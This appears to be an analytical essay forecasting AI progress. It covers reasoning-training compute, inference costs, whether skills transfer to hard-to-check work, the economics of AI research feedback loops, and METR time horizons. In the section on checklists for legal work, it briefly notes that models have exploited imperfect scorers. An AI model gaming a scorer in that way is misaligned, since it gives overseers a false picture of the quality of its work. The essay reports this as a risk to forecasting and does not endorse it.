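Taking logarithms gives t = 2 / (1/4 − log₁₀5/12), or about 10.4 months. If the total grows fourfold a year, t is 10.0 months. A tenfold change in the starting share moves the date by only about five months. It takes about 16 months from 0.1% and about five from 10%.

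The 1% figure is a reasonable guess for early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost roughly $1 million, at a time when the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were moving quickly towards spending hundreds of millions and billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion is a thousandfold increase, which would take one year at the pace of growth from o1 to o3.

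Once reasoning training has caught up, the compute used for it grows about fivefold a year instead of a thousandfold. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI's charts suggest, the yearly gain from added compute then falls by about three-quarters. Epoch AI expected this to happen within a year or so, but said developers might run out of suitable hard problems even sooner. It also said better data and algorithms might have produced most of the early gains, which could then continue after growth in compute slowed.

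So far there is no sign of a drop that large. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the rise was about 16 points a year.

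In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose at an annual rate of about 18 points from o1-mini to o3, 12 points from o3 to the end of 2025, and 15 points in the first half of 2026. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the differences between these rates mean little.

This counts against forecasts of a sharp slowdown in 2026. It doesn't refute the argument about compute, because the index also reflects better base models, better methods and longer answers. The scale-up may also have taken longer than the example assumes. If reinforcement learning now uses about 20% of training compute, as outsiders guess, that share can grow at most fivefold.

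It is also unclear how much of the faster progress came from reasoning training. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year after April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the slower trend for other models ends then and can't show whether progress without reasoning training would have sped up too.

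A slowdown that began in autumn 2026 would take a while to show in the scores. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, and its 90% prediction interval for a new record model on that date runs from about 166 to 176. A model that barely beat GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 would still fit the trend. In November, Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, so newer scores may not be exactly comparable with older ones.

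### Paying for every answer

A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for longer answers every time the model writes one. A $100 million training run spread over ten billion answers adds one cent to each. If making the answers ten times as long raises their cost from 5 cents to 50, the developer pays an extra 45 cents for each answer, however many the model produces.

Ord concluded from the o1 charts that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making answers longer, which is why he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. If he is right, once developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning cheaply, they can only make answers longer still. That gives a model more time but doesn't improve each step of its reasoning.

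In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted much of this but disputed that the burden lasts. It estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, train models to reason more concisely, and improve chips and the software that runs the models. In Epoch AI's example, an AI model can at first build the web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000. Two years later, the same work would cost $500 at the faster rate or $2,000 at the slower one.

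High costs then delay a capability's use. If a task first costs C, is worth V to the customer, and gets cheaper by a factor f each year, it becomes worth doing after

log(C/V) / log f years

The price of the $50,000 interface would take 2 years to reach the $500 a customer would pay if prices fell tenfold each year, and 2.9 years if they fell fivefold. A forecast of when a model can first do something should therefore give a quite different date from a forecast of when most firms will use it.

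Price data support both sides. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a fast fall in the price of a given benchmark score, but it reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so the price of last year's performance can fall while the price of the best available performance rises.

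In one case in November 2026, performance at the frontier got cheaper. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its token prices by only 20%, so the new model must have used well under half as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output. These are the company's own figures for one benchmark.

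Models of equal ability can also differ a good deal in cost. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on a widely used index in September, but GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

Rising inference costs can also reflect larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. If an agent spends $5 on a job that takes a person an hour and $50 on one that takes ten hours, its cost rises tenfold, but so does the cost of hiring the person. Spending $50 on the one-hour job would be less efficient. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably did not come from spending more on the same task, which it considers unsustainable.

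Epoch AI mentions another trend that would ease the problem. Models' ability to reason without writing anything down has been improving exponentially, apparently for reasons other than reinforcement learning. If this continues, tasks that once needed a long chain of thought will need a much shorter one.

The five- to tenfold estimate may still be too optimistic for real work. It comes mostly from benchmarks, where small models trained on a larger model's answers do unusually well. Such models tend to be less reliable on other tasks. Demand could also push prices up. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to make the most capable models more expensive while everyday users move to smaller ones. Ord's forecast concerns 2027 and later, so none of this evidence tests it yet.

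### Whether skill spreads beyond checkable tasks

In a 2025 essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI based its forecast on how well verifiers can check different kinds of work. It gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI would be better than any human mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days. It expected most economically valuable work, which is harder to check, to lag well behind. It also thought reasoning models would not automate all of AI research within a few years.

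The mathematical half of this forecast now looks likely to come true, though nobody has run the test, which would require mathematical statements chosen without regard to whether a model could solve them. The other half has held up fairly well too. In the same month as the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best score on AutomationBench, a test of ordinary business workflows, was 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

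Epoch AI also tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* says that none of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. One employer's standard is a narrow test, but the result shows that a model can lead on a broad set of benchmarks and still not be good enough for a particular job.

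Ethan Mollick, who tests new models for his newsletter One Useful Thing, gives a more favourable account in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps in many areas. When he asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Doing all this from one request takes a wide range of skills. But it will take a year to find out whether the business makes money, and that kind of delay makes it hard to train a model on such tasks.

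The most striking claim of transfer is Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Hindustan Times reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, a large gain within about two months. But "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on similar tasks, and a simulator can easily check whether a robot has completed a task such as unscrewing a cap. The result is therefore better evidence that skill transfers to new tasks whose results are easy to check than that it transfers to tasks whose results are not.

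Developers can also find ways to check more kinds of tasks. One legal benchmark gives the model several documents and a detailed brief, and passes only work that meets every requirement. Work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. Companies can write similar checklists of requirements for training, which could bring much of office work within reach of reinforcement learning even without transfer from other tasks. However, a checklist covers only what its writers thought of, and models have learned to exploit imperfect scorers before.

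A forecaster who believes that skills transfer poorly can still expect rapid progress in law or accounting, where experts can write down what good work requires. Progress should be slowest where experts disagree about what good work requires, or find out only years later.

### Models that help build their successors

The simplest form of the feedback argument is Gwern's point that one model's checked solutions become training data for the next. By 2026 the argument had broadened to include AI research, with models writing the code, running the experiments and improving the training methods that produce better models.

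Both leading companies publish measures of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how people first wrote all the code themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the main figures: Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

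OpenAI has published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. According to Willison (2026), it rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last increase came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

None of these numbers measures progress in research. Eight times as much code may include many changes that hardly matter, and spending on agents doesn't show that their results are useful. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. OpenAI's figures give a more direct sign that its agents depend on people, since more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

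Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort, e is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more ECI point, and c converts a proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency into ECI points. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computation.

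They set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They put c at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. Ideas also get harder to find, so with r = 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the same pace. Those 4.5 points would therefore have to double research productivity, which means each point must raise it by about 15%. From what engineers report about their own productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%, so 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half.

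A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. With these numbers, its strength is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. In the long run, a loop of strength s multiplies the growth that comes from other inputs by 1/(1 − s), which is about 2.5 here. But progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

The verdict depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, taken from a study of pretraining, but they also list a tenfold estimate for all stages of training. With the tenfold figure, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.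 The 9% is based on surveys that disagree, with reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in one and about 4 times in another. Cunningham and colleagues also say the effect has been increasing.

Even a loop above the threshold could run into bottlenecks. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, agents that propose ideas faster will mostly have to wait for chips to test them.

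AI agents may also improve some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half the computation, and agents cut the computation for one of them to a tenth. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that part can raise this above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains in parts that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Feedback could therefore speed up mathematics and programming while doing little for the wider economy.

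*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. Once it has picked those, it contributes nothing more until someone builds a taller robot. A company that first puts agents to work on an old codebase may therefore measure a burst of easy improvements that it cannot repeat.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and most of the easy improvements were gone. METR estimated that each further one percent took people about 16 hours, or $2,500. Six AI models then worked on a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. METR estimates that people could have gained about four percent for that money, but stresses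 that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. According to The Decoder, the agents made only small contributions.

Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold, who work at METR, call their calibration a very loose first draft in a July note (METR, 2026). They say that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

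### What the published forecasts assume

METR also maintains the measure that forecasters of rapid progress cite most, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's table of January 2026, it was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

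Any extrapolation depends heavily on the doubling time. A 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 128 hours after a year, or about three working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the average since 2019, it reaches about 52 hours.

But 16 hours is also where the measurement becomes unreliable. In May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's current tasks can't measure longer horizons well. Trend lines past that point partly reflect the forecaster's assumptions.

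Time horizons also say little about which version of the barrier holds. If a task consists of n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, then it completes the whole task half the time when

n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% reliability per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. With 99.5% reliability, that horizon is about 138 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, even if the model has learned no new kind of step. We would expect training that mainly makes models more reliable to produce a fast-growing horizon, and this growth can have very large practical effects even if the concept limit is real.

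A simple extrapolation of METR's time horizon assumes that something will replace the one-off growth in reasoning training, and that customers will pay for the longer runs. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so applying the trend to other jobs also assumes that the gains transfer to them. The extrapolation includes feedback only to the extent that feedback has already affected the trend.

AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives feedback a much larger role. Its April 2026 update used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and in its forecasts, agents speed up the research that leads to better agents. These forecasts depend heavily on numbers like the 9% estimate. If that figure stays at 9%, much of the acceleration will have to come from continued growth in chips and staff. Progress could speed up even without that growth if the figure passes the threshold.

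In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported far later dates from its survey of experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where progress is slowest. Someone can expect the horizon to keep doubling every four months and still give a late date if they think a few kinds of work will remain hard to check for decades. The institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

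The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a plateau, continued progress at the recent rate and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. Shortages of data or energy could cause the plateau, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause the acceleration.
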